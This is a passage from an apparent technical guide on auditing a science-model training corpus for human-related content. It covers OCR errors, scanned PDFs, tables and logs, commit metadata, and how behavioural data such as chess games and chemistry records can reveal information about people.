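Approximate matching is of limited help with misread letters. A search that allows one letter to be added, removed or changed will match "mother" with "other", but not with "rnother", which is two changes away. A search that allows two changes finds "rnother", but also common words such as "another" and "matter". A better method is to add common misreadings to the list. "Rnother" isn't an English word, so it should cause hardly any false alarms.

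#### Software that writes too much

Newer OCR software often uses a vision-language model, which generates text from an image of the page. It produces fewer non-words than older software, but its errors are harder to spot because they read like ordinary prose.

Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to complete unfinished sentences when given only the page image, and invented longer passages when the image was unclear. This happened much less when they added text and layout information from the PDF file, but scans usually have none. They also designed the output format to let GPT-4o return no text, so that it would not describe photographs. Without such a precaution, a picture of a child could enter a text corpus as a written description of the child.

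Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), an account of building a large training corpus from PDFs, reports a similar problem with another model, RolmOCR. It made up fluent text on about 0.1 per cent of pages, most of them blank or filled with graphics. In the published example, it turned an otherwise blank page with some decorative handwriting into three paragraphs about social relationships and "sustainable communities", adding human-related content to a page that had almost no text.

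All the invented passages the team noticed began with "The", so they searched for pages starting that way and had a second model check whether each page was blank or contained only graphics. This removes the errors they knew about, but the search would miss an invented passage that opened differently. An auditor who reads only the OCR output can't tell that such a passage is invented. Comparing a sample of pages with their originals is the surest way to find these errors.

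### Scanned papers and PDFs

Most images in a science corpus are probably pages and figures from papers. When Poznanski and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 707 pages from PDFs on the web, it labelled 60 per cent as academic.

A PDF file is a set of drawing instructions that put each letter or image in a particular place. Software can usually extract the letters directly from a file created on a computer. A scan has only a picture of each page, sometimes with a hidden layer of text from an earlier OCR run. An auditor should find out whether the developer uses this hidden text or runs OCR again, because the two versions can differ and only one will reach the model.

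#### How many need OCR

The FinePDFs corpus contains 475 million documents and roughly 3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025). It began as a pool of 1.29 billion PDFs from Common Crawl. Hugging Face could not afford to run OCR on all of them, so the team labelled a sample and trained a small classifier to pick the files that needed it.

In the labelled sample, 144 of 1,388 complete files needed OCR, or about 10 per cent. Of the files that Common Crawl had cut short, usually because they were too large, 83 of 232 needed it, or 36 per cent. If those shares held for the whole pool, about 13 per cent of the PDFs would need OCR. The classifier sent 29 per cent, or 368.8 million files, to OCR because the team preferred unnecessary OCR to missed scans.

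It still made mistakes in both directions, with an F1 of 71 per cent for files that needed OCR. Ordinary extraction finds little or no text in a misclassified scan. That does no harm as long as the model receives the same output, but the developer would have to repeat the audit after switching to better extraction software. Nearly 14 per cent of the files sent to OCR failed during processing, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Logging failed files keeps the audit from counting them as clean.

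#### How accurate it is

Poznanski and colleagues trained olmOCR, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate GPT-4o's transcriptions. On average, 87.5 per cent of its words matched GPT-4o's. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same pages matched on 95.4 per cent of words, so even a perfect imitation would probably not have scored much above that.

These figures measure agreement between models, and GPT-4o can be wrong too. Agreement also varied by page, and on 158 of 1,221 pages (13 per cent) olmOCR matched less than 70 per cent of GPT-4o's words. The team had removed non-English documents from the web PDFs they used, so the results provide little evidence about other languages. *olmOCR 2* (2025) describes a successor, which may well be more accurate.

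None of this shows how much human-related content an audit misses because of OCR. To measure that, an auditor could transcribe a few hundred scanned pages by hand, run the same keyword list and classifier on the transcripts and the OCR output, and count the passages flagged only in the transcripts.

#### Where people appear in a scientific paper

Some journals print a photograph and a short biography of each author. Dropping the images removes the photograph but leaves the biography, which may include where the author grew up and studied. Acknowledgements often mention relatives and friends. Biographies and acknowledgements usually come at the end of a paper, so in a bound volume of papers they appear throughout.

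This matters when a classifier reads only part of each document. Hugging Face's quality classifiers score the first 2,048 tokens, plus the last 2,048 if a document is longer than 10,000 characters. About one in twenty documents in FinePDFs is longer than 68,000 characters, or very roughly 17,000 tokens, and the classifiers would read only about a quarter of a document that long. Reading part of a document is a sensible way to judge its quality, but an auditor looking for a few lines about somebody's mother has to read all of it.

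Scans of library copies can also contain handwritten margin notes, owners' signatures and borrowing slips. OCR may turn these into nonsense, which limits what a text model can learn from them, but a model trained on the page images receives the handwriting itself. Some notes are only about the equations. Separating these from the rest requires a person who can read the handwriting, or software tested on similar pages.

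Figures can show people too. Medical papers contain photographs of patients, psychology papers show volunteers using equipment, and a botanist may stand next to a tree to show its height. A face detector will miss the botanist if she has her back to the camera, so the auditor also needs a detector for whole bodies. X-rays and brain scans are harder to classify, because they show a human body but little about how people think or behave. The developer should decide how to treat them before the audit starts.

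Even text models can receive words from inside figures. Hugging Face's extraction software copied text out of charts, much of it stray letters and numbers. The team tested filters that removed this text when too small a share of its characters were letters, and a threshold of 80 per cent worked best. This filter removes much of the stray text, such as rows of axis numbers, but keeps names such as "Anna Berg", in which eight of the nine characters are letters. Hugging Face's removal of personal data also misses these names because it covers only email and IP addresses.

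### Read everything, read a sample, or leave images out

Running OCR on everything costs less than it used to. Poznanski and colleagues estimate that olmOCR costs $190 per million pages, compared with $6,240 for GPT-4o at its discounted bulk rate. They represent a page image with about 1,000 tokens. If the developer's model did the same, the 5 billion image tokens in the invented corpus would amount to about 5 million pages.

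| Option | Approximate cost at early 2025 prices | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR on all 5 million pages | $950 | Misses pictures without words |
| GPT-4o on all 5 million pages | $31,200 | Misses pictures without words |
| olmOCR on a sample of 10,000 pages | $2, plus about 28 hours to look at each page for 10 seconds | Doesn't find the other pages that need removing |
| No images in the corpus | No OCR | Loses old journals and diagrams |

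Running OCR on every page makes sense for a corpus of this size. If the developer is training on OCR output, the text already exists and the auditor only has to check it. A multimodal corpus also needs face and body detectors, and someone to review a sample of the images where the detectors found no people.

For a dataset as large as CommonPool, though, the realistic choice is to run OCR on a sample. Running it on all 12.8 billion images would cost about $2.4 million if an image cost as much to read as a page. A sample can show whether the images contain enough human-related content to justify reading the rest or leaving them out.

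A developer can also keep the OCR text of scanned journals and discard all the pictures. This removes pictures of authors, patients and handwriting while keeping most of the science in the text. The model would lose the diagrams, which may matter more in geometry than in algebra.

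## Auditing tables and structured logs

OCR can turn a scanned table into rows of characters, but the auditor still has to work out what the rows mean. Tables and logs make up 8 billion tokens of the invented corpus. Many will be measurements that a science model needs, such as temperatures and voltages, and some will be records of people. Here is an invented table of the second kind:

| c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
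|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 00530 | J45.9 | 2019-03-04 | 1 |
| 71 | 33100 | I21.4 | 2019-03-04 | 3 |
| 8 | 90570 | S52.5 | 2019-03-05 | 1 |
| 52 | 20500 | F32.1 | 2019-03-07 | 2 |
| 29 | 00530 | O80 | 2019-03-09 | 1 |

The columns hold a hospital patient's age, Finnish postcode, diagnosis code, visit date and outcome. The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10, an international list of diseases, in which I21.4 is a type of heart attack and O80 is a normal birth. An outcome of 1 means the patient went home, and 3 means they died. The last row therefore describes a 29-year-old woman from Helsinki who gave birth in March 2019 and went home.

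A keyword list has nothing to match in this table. A topic classifier trained on prose relies on words and sentences, so it will probably treat the table like any other block of figures. The codebook that defines c5 is probably a separate file, and the classifier scores each file on its own. Clear column names would help only partly, because when a classifier splits a long document into chunks, only the first chunk contains the names. There seems to be no published measurement of how often prose classifiers miss such tables.

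Auditing a table by column works better. The auditor recovers the schema (the list of columns and what they mean), infers each column's type from its values, flags the columns that identify or describe people, and then checks combinations of columns.

### Recovering the schema

The schema may be in a README file, a codebook, the database command that created the table, or the paper that the table supplements. Sometimes the only clue is the column names, which are often abbreviated. *Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) gives the example of "esal" for "employee salary". Abbreviations in other languages are harder still. *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) gives a German table with columns called "mandt", "vbeln" and "aedat". Neither an English nor a German keyword list would match "aedat", which is short for "Änderungsdatum" (date of change).

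Language models can expand many of these names. In *NameGuess*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to do this from the names and the table's contents. They report that it matched human performance on a benchmark of 9,200 examples. Cai and colleagues argue that the synthetic data behind such results has major limitations, and that the usual scoring counts many correct expansions as wrong. Their tool beat NameGuess by 4 to 29 per cent on five datasets, and a large repository of environmental data now uses it. But no tool can expand "c1", so the auditor of the hospital table has to start from the values.

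### Inferring types from values

Simple checks can reveal a lot about a table with thousands of rows. Whole numbers between 0 and about 100 could be ages, percentages or temperatures. Five-digit strings that begin with zeros are codes rather than quantities, though spreadsheet software may have turned 00530 into 530. If nearly every value in c3 is on the ICD-10 list, the column almost certainly holds diagnoses, and c1 then probably holds ages. Since c5 has only three distinct values, it must be a category, but identifying which one requires the codebook.

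Researchers call the automatic version of this "semantic column typing". *Sherlock* (2019), by Hulsebos and colleagues, was an early machine-learning system for it. *Attribute-Based Semantic Type Detection and Data Quality Assessment* (2024) reports that Sherlock was trained on more than 680,000 columns to recognize 78 types.

In *Evaluating Knowledge Generation and Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Column Type Annotation*, Korini and Bizer (2025) tested large language models on tables much like the hospital's. They replaced any column names with "Column 1", "Column 2" and so on, and showed each model only the first five rows. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

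| Test tables | Possible types | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTAB V2 sample (websites) | 50 | 56.0 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Limaye (Wikipedia) | 26 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| WikiTURL sample (Wikipedia) | 66 | 15.0 | 55.3 | 61.5 |

The SOTAB and WikiTURL samples cover subjects such as films, books and food, where many cells contain words. Columns of bare numbers, such as c1 and c5, are probably harder to classify. Choosing from a long list of types may also be harder. In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), every method scored lower on a dataset with 122 types than on one with 80, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

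Column typers also do badly on unfamiliar tables. *LakeHopper* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one system's accuracy fell from 90 to 35 per cent when researchers moved it to a new collection. Large language models don't need retraining for each collection, but in the paper's own experiments they gave between 2.7 and 47.6 per cent of columns a type that wasn't on the list of allowed types.

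In *LakeHopper*, a small classifier proposes a type for each column, and a large model answers only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". People then label batches of columns similar to those for which the large model answered "no" or "I don't know". This brought the classifier close to its best possible accuracy with less than 6 per cent of the usual labels. An auditor can use the same method, since "Does this column describe people?" is easier to answer than which of 78 types fits best. An audit can also use answers that aren't on the list, such as "patient age", which would be useless to a database.

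### Flagging columns about people

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, measured how well software finds sensitive columns. They hand-labelled 2,061 columns in 66 tables from GitTables, a collection of tables from GitHub. They compared two widely used tools, Google Cloud DLP and Microsoft's Presidio, with language models working in two steps. First, the model is given a column's name and five of its values, and classifies the column as one of 27 types of personal data or none of them. Then it is given five full rows of the table and classifies the column as sensitive or not in that context. A column of addresses might not be sensitive, for example, if the addresses belong to companies.

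| Tool | Recall, first step | Precision, first step | Recall, both steps | Precision, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud DLP | 63% | 53% | – | – |
| Presidio | 62% | 52% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 86% | 63% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 49% | 81% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97% | 57% | 94% | 73% |

The two standard tools missed more than a third of the sensitive columns. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B missed 3 per cent after the first step and 6 per cent after both steps. For a domain-restricted model, I would use only the first step and accept the false alarms, because some of the columns counted as false alarms are worth flagging for this purpose. For example, Telkamp and Hulsebos found that models often flagged columns of names that the human labels didn't count as sensitive.

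Most of the models also classified columns of generic ID numbers as harmless. They usually identified the type in the first step and then rejected it in the second. This is a serious mistake, because an ID number can connect a patient's visits in one file to a name in another. The auditor should look for columns in different files that share many values.

The models in this test could read the real column names, so recall would probably be lower on columns named c1 to c5. Five values are also too few to check a notes column that is blank in most rows and has a nurse's comment in row 4,000. Any column that contains long strings needs the ordinary text tools, run on every row. Speed is less of a problem, since Qwen3 14B took 1.62 seconds per column, or about 19 days for a million columns on one machine.

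### Checking combinations

Several columns in the hospital table might together identify someone, even though no single column does. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (Aghili, Li and Khomh, 2024) cites a study by Sweeney and colleagues in which postcode, date of birth and sex singled out more than 86 per cent of US citizens. Finland has about 5.6 million people and 3,000 postcodes. If people were spread evenly across postcodes and 100 ages, about 19 people would share a given postcode and age, and probably only one of them gave birth on a particular day.

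An auditor can check a real table by counting how many rows share each combination of values. In the hospital table, two patients have the same postcode, but every pair of age and postcode occurs only once. A table of places and times needs similar care, because someone's movements can identify them.

If the hospital replaced every age with a ten-year band and deleted the postcodes, the table might be safe to publish, but a model could still learn from it which illnesses people get at which ages and how often they die. Combinations of columns also show whether a table is about people. For example, the same column of ages describes patients if it appears next to diagnosis codes and pine trees if it appears next to "Pinus sylvestris".

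### Turning logs into tables

A log is easier to audit once its lines are in columns. Log-parsing software does this by grouping similar lines and replacing the parts that vary with an asterisk. Take two invented lines:

- `Failed password for anna from 10.0.0.7 port 52144`
- `Failed password for mikko from 10.0.0.9 port 40312`

Both lines fit the template `Failed password for * from * port *`. The auditor can read the template once, even if a million lines match it, and then treat the user names, addresses and port numbers as three columns.

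The auditor should also read the templates themselves. If Anna is the only person who ever mistyped a password, her name never varies in that message, so the software leaves it in the template. Messages that people typed rarely resemble each other and may produce a new template for almost every line, so templates that match only one line are a good place to look for human writing.

Aghili and colleagues ran a parser called Drain on 2,000-line samples from each of 25 public log datasets and recorded which fields each dataset contained.

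| Field | Share of datasets | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 100% | When someone was active |
| IP address | 80% | A household or an employer |
| File path | 72% | A user name, as in `/home/anna` |
| Identifier for a job, process or device | 72% | Which lines belong together |
| Host name | 44% | A company or university department |
| Web address | 24% | What someone read or searched for |
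| User name | 8% | A particular person |

Only two of the 25 datasets had a separate field for user names, but names can also appear in file paths and messages. One host name in the study, `proxy.cse.cuhk.edu.hk`, showed that its user was in the computer science department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The publishers of a few datasets had already removed or disguised some addresses and user IDs, so the shares in untouched logs may be slightly higher.

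A field matters only if it relates to something a person did. Every dataset had timestamps, but many of these timestamps record a machine's routine, such as the one in a sample line that reports a supercomputer node's temperature. The times of logins, searches and messages record what people did, and they matter more if a session identifier connects them. In 2006, AOL published 20 million searches without names, and others identified several of the users from their searches. An auditor should therefore decode any encoded fields and then read each session's lines together.

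Free-text messages in any language go to the classifiers used for ordinary prose. Removing the template first helps, because the classifier then processes the message without the surrounding numbers.

### Chat logs in a code dataset

Some logs consist almost entirely of people talking. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe *The Stack*, a large public dataset of source code from GitHub. They excluded files ending in `.log`, but their list of programming-language extensions includes `.irclog` and `.weechatlog`, which are both chat logs. IRC is an old chat system popular with programmers, and WeeChat is a program for using it. Each line normally has a time, a nickname and whatever the person typed, which could be about a bug or something personal, such as a sick child.

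This is probably because Kocetkov and colleagues took the list from a GitHub page where someone had collected the file extensions for hundreds of "languages" without separating code from other text. They used it to gather files in 370 of those languages for version 1.1 of The Stack. A model receives the chat logs only if its developer selects them. The developers of StarCoder, the 2023 predecessor of StarCoder 2, chose 86 languages from a later version of The Stack.

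Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains names and email addresses. Its documentation is inconsistent about `.csv`, which appears on both the list of excluded extensions and the list of programming languages. An auditor should count the extensions in the files the developer downloaded rather than rely on either list.

### Commit times and time zones

Programmers save changes to shared code in units called commits. Git, the usual software for this, records each commit's time and local offset from UTC (universal time), along with the author's name and email address. Git might store the time as `1709588040 +0200`. The first number is the count of seconds since the start of 1970, and it corresponds to 21:34 UTC on 4 March 2024. The second is the two-hour offset, which makes the local time 23:34 on a Monday.

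A single late commit reveals little, but a few hundred by the same author show when that person usually starts work, whether they work at weekends and when they go on holiday. The UTC offsets in the timestamps also give clues to the author's location. Finland and South Africa are both at +0200 in January, but Finland moves to +0300 in summer, so the offset on a July commit can distinguish them. If the offset changes to +0900 for two weeks, the author may have gone to Japan.

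*Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) used such clues to place contributors to public code in 12 world regions. The data covered 2.2 billion commits by 43 million authors. For each commit, the researchers listed the places that had the recorded UTC offset on that date, scored each place by how common the author's names are there, and chose the region with the highest total. Many computers record an offset of zero, which appears in 22 per cent of commits from the 2020s. For those commits, the researchers relied on country endings in email addresses, such as `.fr`.

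The method is better suited to broad trends than to individuals. Within four neighbouring time zones, it assigned 22.7 per cent of commits to Africa, compared with only 2.7 per cent when email addresses were used. Rossi and Zacchiroli suggest that European names caused the difference, since Eric, for example, is more popular in Ghana than in France or Britain. They studied where people work, so their results don't show how accurately commits reveal someone's working hours. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2022) guesses a gender for 64.1 per cent of authors from their names alone, and warns that such guesses are biased in some cultures.

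Commit metadata can reach a model even when the developer trains only on finished code, because the dataset may include patch files, which programmers use to send each other changes. A patch that Git has prepared for email begins with the author's name, email address, local time and UTC offset. The Stack's list of extensions includes both `.patch` and `.diff`. If the developer trains on commits directly, the auditor should check whether the training text includes these fields or only the code and the message.

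### What dropping data files leaves behind

Builders of code datasets often remove data files because a coding model learns very little from long runs of numbers. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used file extensions to remove CSV and JSON files from their code collection, and also removed any file in which at least 75 per cent of the characters were digits.

These rules cover only the code, about 14 per cent of the corpus's 2 trillion tokens. They would exclude a CSV file of voltages from the code collection, but the rest of the corpus includes more than a million financial PDFs with a great deal of structured data. It also includes all of Wikidata, a database of about 100 million items with facts about a great many people. The builders converted the database into simple statements such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

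The digit rule would miss the hospital table, so only its file extension would get it removed. Saved as CSV, the table is only about two-thirds digits, and commas, hyphens and line breaks make up most of the rest.

StarCoder's developers kept a JSON file if it had between 50 and 5,000 characters and more than half of them were letters (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023, *StarCoder*). This rule removed about 70 per cent of the JSON files and 98 per cent of their volume. A similar rule for YAML, a format common in configuration files, removed about 20 per cent of the files and 90 per cent of the volume.

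Short, wordy files are the ones most likely to describe someone. Here is the first patient again, as a JSON record with proper names for the columns:

`{"age":34,"postcode":"00530","diagnosis":"asthma","visit_date":"2019-03-04","outcome":"discharged"}`

Anyone can read this record, and it passes the rule because 52 of its 99 characters are letters. A file could hold nearly fifty records like it. If the file used the column names c1 to c5 and the original codes instead, a model could barely interpret it, and the rule would delete it because only about a tenth of its characters would be letters.

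Li and colleagues also asked volunteers to look through samples of files. More than half of those ending in `.sld` were XML, a format for structured data, and many MATLAB files held large blocks of numbers, so they added filters for both. However, their filter for web pages can keep data an auditor would want to catch, such as a table of patients, because the table counts as visible text and the filter keeps any page where visible text makes up at least a fifth of the code.

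Programmers also paste tables into source files as test data, and database dumps store whole tables as SQL commands. The SQL files that Kocetkov and colleagues collected averaged about 141 kilobytes before they filtered by licence, twenty times the average for their Python files, probably because many were dumps. The SQL files with permissive licences averaged 14 kilobytes.

To find tables pasted into text files, an auditor can search every file for HTML table tags, SQL `INSERT` commands, and runs of lines with the same number of commas, tabs or vertical bars. The auditor then runs the same column checks on each table as on a CSV file. Pasted tables can be easier to interpret than CSV files because the text around them often explains what the columns mean.

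## Finding what behavioural data reveals about people

Column checks work when a column records something about a person, such as their age or the time they logged in. A file of chess games without the players' names and ratings has no such column. A topic classifier can correctly label the remaining moves, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Qh5`, as "not about people", but they still depend on each player's skill, which openings they know and what they tend to overlook.

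The auditor has to run experiments to find any of this, because closer reading won't reveal it. A prediction test checks whether a program can work out something about the people from their records alone. A probe test checks whether a model trained on the records comes to represent the same thing without being trained to. Both tests work on the log fields and commit times described earlier, but the best evidence comes from chess, because there are records of billions of online games, with a rating for each player.

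### Why predicting moves involves judging the player

A player's skill is a latent variable in a file of chess moves. It isn't recorded, but knowing it helps to predict the next move. Suppose a pawn stands unprotected, and taking it loses the queen three moves later. Weak players take the pawn 60 per cent of the time and strong players 10 per cent. If both groups are equally common, a model without information about the player's group does best by predicting a 35 per cent chance that the player takes the pawn. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.93 bits. Given the player's group, the average falls to 0.72 bits.

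Training reduces this uncertainty, so it favours an internal estimate of skill whenever earlier moves contain clues to it. A single move can be a strong clue. If a player takes the pawn, Bayes' rule gives

P(weak | takes) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

and the new estimate helps to predict every later move in the game. The same reasoning applies to anything else about players that affects their moves, such as tiredness or a favourite opening. The numbers here are invented, and whether a real model learns such estimates is something to measure.

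### What moves reveal about players

A basic prediction test can run on a desktop computer. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) sorted games from the chess site Lichess into seven skill groups by the players' average rating. They trained a separate n-gram model on each group, treating every move as a word, and assigned each new game to the group whose model gave its moves the highest probability. Using only the first eight moves by each player, this method picked the right group 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

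The n-gram models used only the previous four half-moves and had no information about where the pieces stood. Accuracy fell to 26.8 per cent with 100 half-moves of evidence, mainly because the method began to misclassify the weakest and strongest players. More evidence shouldn't make a good classifier worse, so the fall probably reflects the limits of n-grams. When such a crude model succeeds, the information must be in the data, but a better model may still find something where it fails.

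Chess moves can also identify the player. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted a method for recognising speakers by their voices. They trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same player got similar lists. To identify someone, they took 100 of that person's games and another 100 games from each candidate, averaged the lists in each set, and picked the candidate whose average was closest to the person's. They compared this with a much simpler method that only counts which moves a player makes in five consecutive turns.

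| Games used | Candidates | Network correct | Simple method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole games | 2,844 | 98% | 93% |
| From about move 15 | 2,844 | 86% | 24% |
| From about move 15, including less active players | 41,184 | 54% | 8% |
| From about move 15, top-ranked players | 2,157 | 31% | 4% |

Players memorise a few openings and repeat them, which makes the first row less impressive. The other rows depend on decisions in the middle of the game, where most positions are new. The network did as well on players who were not in its training data as on those who were. It also identified 92.6 per cent of players in a narrow band of ratings around 1900. The smaller pool made that task easier, but the result shows that the network detects more than skill.

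A model trained on chess games without names can learn that some games resemble each other, but it can't name a player unless another file connects the style to a person. Chess files usually begin with headers that give the ratings and other details of the game. An auditor should check that the developer has removed these headers, because they state ratings that the model would otherwise have to infer from the moves.

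#### Predicting individual mistakes

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, a set of nine networks that predict what an average human at a given rating will play, and trained a separate copy further on each player's own games. This raised move-prediction accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. The personal models predicted both good moves and serious blunders better than Maia did. Given 100 games from each player, they also identified 98 per cent of players from a pool of 400, without having been trained to identify players.

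The personal models could recognise players from their mistakes alone, so a person's mistakes seem to be part of their style. It is less clear how well the method works without openings. The 2020 paper reports similar results from the later parts of games. But when the same team compared their two methods in 2022 on games from about move 15, the personal models identified 55 per cent of the 400 players, while the newer network identified 95 per cent.

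Later models need less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extends Maia-2, a single network for all skill levels, by learning a separate list of numbers for each player instead of using one shared by everyone with the same rating. *Amadeus* (2026) has models of individual players play each other and compares the results with real games between those players that were kept out of training. But *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) still describes modelling particular champions as an open challenge.

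### Likes, locations and purchases

Other behavioural records can reveal things that matter more than chess skill. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. They reduced each person's Likes to a short list of numbers and used regression to predict traits from those numbers. Their model could tell a Democrat from a Republican in 85 per cent of cases, and a gay man from a heterosexual man in 88 per cent.

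In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four such points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. As with the chess players, naming a person still requires outside information, such as where that person was on four occasions.

In 2023, Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish registers to predict outcomes such as early death. It is a less useful guide for this part of an audit because its inputs included jobs, incomes and diagnoses, which a check of the columns would flag straight away.

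An auditor can run the prediction test on clicks or purchases in the same way if the age, sex or home region of some customers is known. The auditor trains the software on one set of customers and tests it on another. All of a customer's records have to be in the same set. Otherwise, the software may match the purchases to that person and repeat the trait given in training, which would make the trait look more predictable than it is.

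### Chemists' habits in chemistry data

A science corpus also contains behavioural data, because a scientist chose almost every experiment in it. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines a family of crystals that chemists grow using amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. A public database held 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 different amines, and 17 per cent of the amines appeared in 79 per cent of the structures.

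Chemists might have had good reasons to prefer the popular amines, so Jia and colleagues tested whether those amines were cheaper or worked better. They chose 55 amines that were all easy to buy and found no significant difference in price between popular and unpopular ones. Then they ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. At least one experiment produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 unpopular ones. Popularity therefore seems to come from habit and from copying earlier papers. Similarly, the laboratory's own notebooks showed that three students ran almost all of their 557 reactions at pH 8, the value in the first published report.

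These habits also affected what models learned. Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, then tested the best of each on 110 new experiments. The model trained on human choices was right 69 per cent of the time and found 46 per cent of the successful reactions, compared with 79 and 85 per cent for the model trained on random reactions. Nobody probed the models for a representation of chemists, but a model that learns to reproduce this dataset will also reproduce the chemists' preferences.

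More automation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 high-throughput experiments, which test many conditions at once. Most of the reactions are in the dataset because a chemist had tried them and failed, and cost or availability influenced the choice of reagents. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes the preference for familiar conditions as a rational strategy for chemists who want a reaction to succeed.

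#### Recognising the chemist from the molecule

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tried to identify a molecule's maker from its structure alone. They used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological effects, and limited the test to 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and 600 molecules each. Their software described each molecule by 2,048 yes-or-no structural features. To prevent it from succeeding by recognising near-copies, they kept molecules with the same core structure together in either the training or the test data.

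The software's top guess was one of the paper's authors 27 per cent of the time, and its top five guesses included an author 60 per cent of the time. Guessing from how often each author appears would score 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. Some listed authors never design molecules, so the software is probably identifying research groups more than individuals.

Blevins and Quigley then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein from the protein's name and the list of author probabilities, without the molecule's structure. They measured how often it ranked an active molecule above an inactive one, where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.652, and a model given the structure scored 0.656. This suggests that some of what looks like chemical knowledge could be knowledge of which research groups work on which proteins.

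The comparison is weaker than it appears, because the author probabilities still contain much of the molecule's structure. Simple classifiers could recover individual structural features from them with a typical score of about 0.9 on the same scale. So the second model may still have been using the molecule's structure, in a different form. The identification result doesn't have this problem and is more useful for an audit, because it shows that a table of molecules with no names in it still carries information about who made them.

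### Looking for skill inside a chess model

None of these studies shows that a model picks up such information when its only task is to predict the next token. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested this directly by training two language models on 16 million Lichess games written as plain text, with each character as a token. The larger model, with 50 million parameters in 16 layers, started from random weights and received neither the rules of chess nor any ratings. After training, 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal, and it scored 64 per cent against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest level, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying memorised games.

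Karvonen then looked for skill in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a game. He used a linear probe, which multiplies each of the 512 activations by a weight and adds up the results. For two groups of players, the probe amounts to

p(strong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Only w and b change when the probe learns. The chess model stays as it was. A probe this simple has little capacity to work out a player's skill by itself, so if it succeeds, the model has probably done most of the work.

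The probe classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. Other probes predicted what stood on each square of the board. The table gives accuracy in per cent on games that were in neither the model's nor the probes' training data.

| Network | Skill group | Contents of a square |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 90.5 | 99.6 |
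| 16 layers, untrained | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| 8 layers, trained | 88.6 | 99.1 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 70.2 | 75.0 |

#### Why the untrained network matters

A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can still pick up cues in the text, such as how often certain moves occur. In this test, those cues were enough for 69.3 per cent accuracy. Only the further 21 points, up to the trained network's 90.5 per cent, are evidence that training produced an estimate of skill. Comparing the trained network with a coin toss instead would credit the model with nearly twice as much.

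Karvonen first trained a probe to predict a player's exact rating, but this was a poor test. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with only 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were by players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a vague guess was never far off. Separating the groups by 500 points made the difference between the trained and untrained networks clearer. It also made the task easier, so the 90.5 per cent does not measure how well the model tells apart players with closer ratings.

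#### Why the intervention matters

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To check whether the chess model used its estimate of skill, Karvonen changed the estimate and watched the model play. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and called the result the skill vector, v. During play he replaced the activations a with a + αv, where α sets the size of the change. The model played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest Stockfish. The table shows its win rate in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win.

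| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The falls are weak evidence, because damaging a network in almost any way will make it play worse. The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is much harder to produce by accident. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like beginners' play, so the model continued as beginners would, and that adding skill partly reversed this. In support of this explanation, the probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 randomised games as low skill. There was less to gain from the normal starting position, perhaps because the average training game was already better than the model could play.

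### Models that are told the rating

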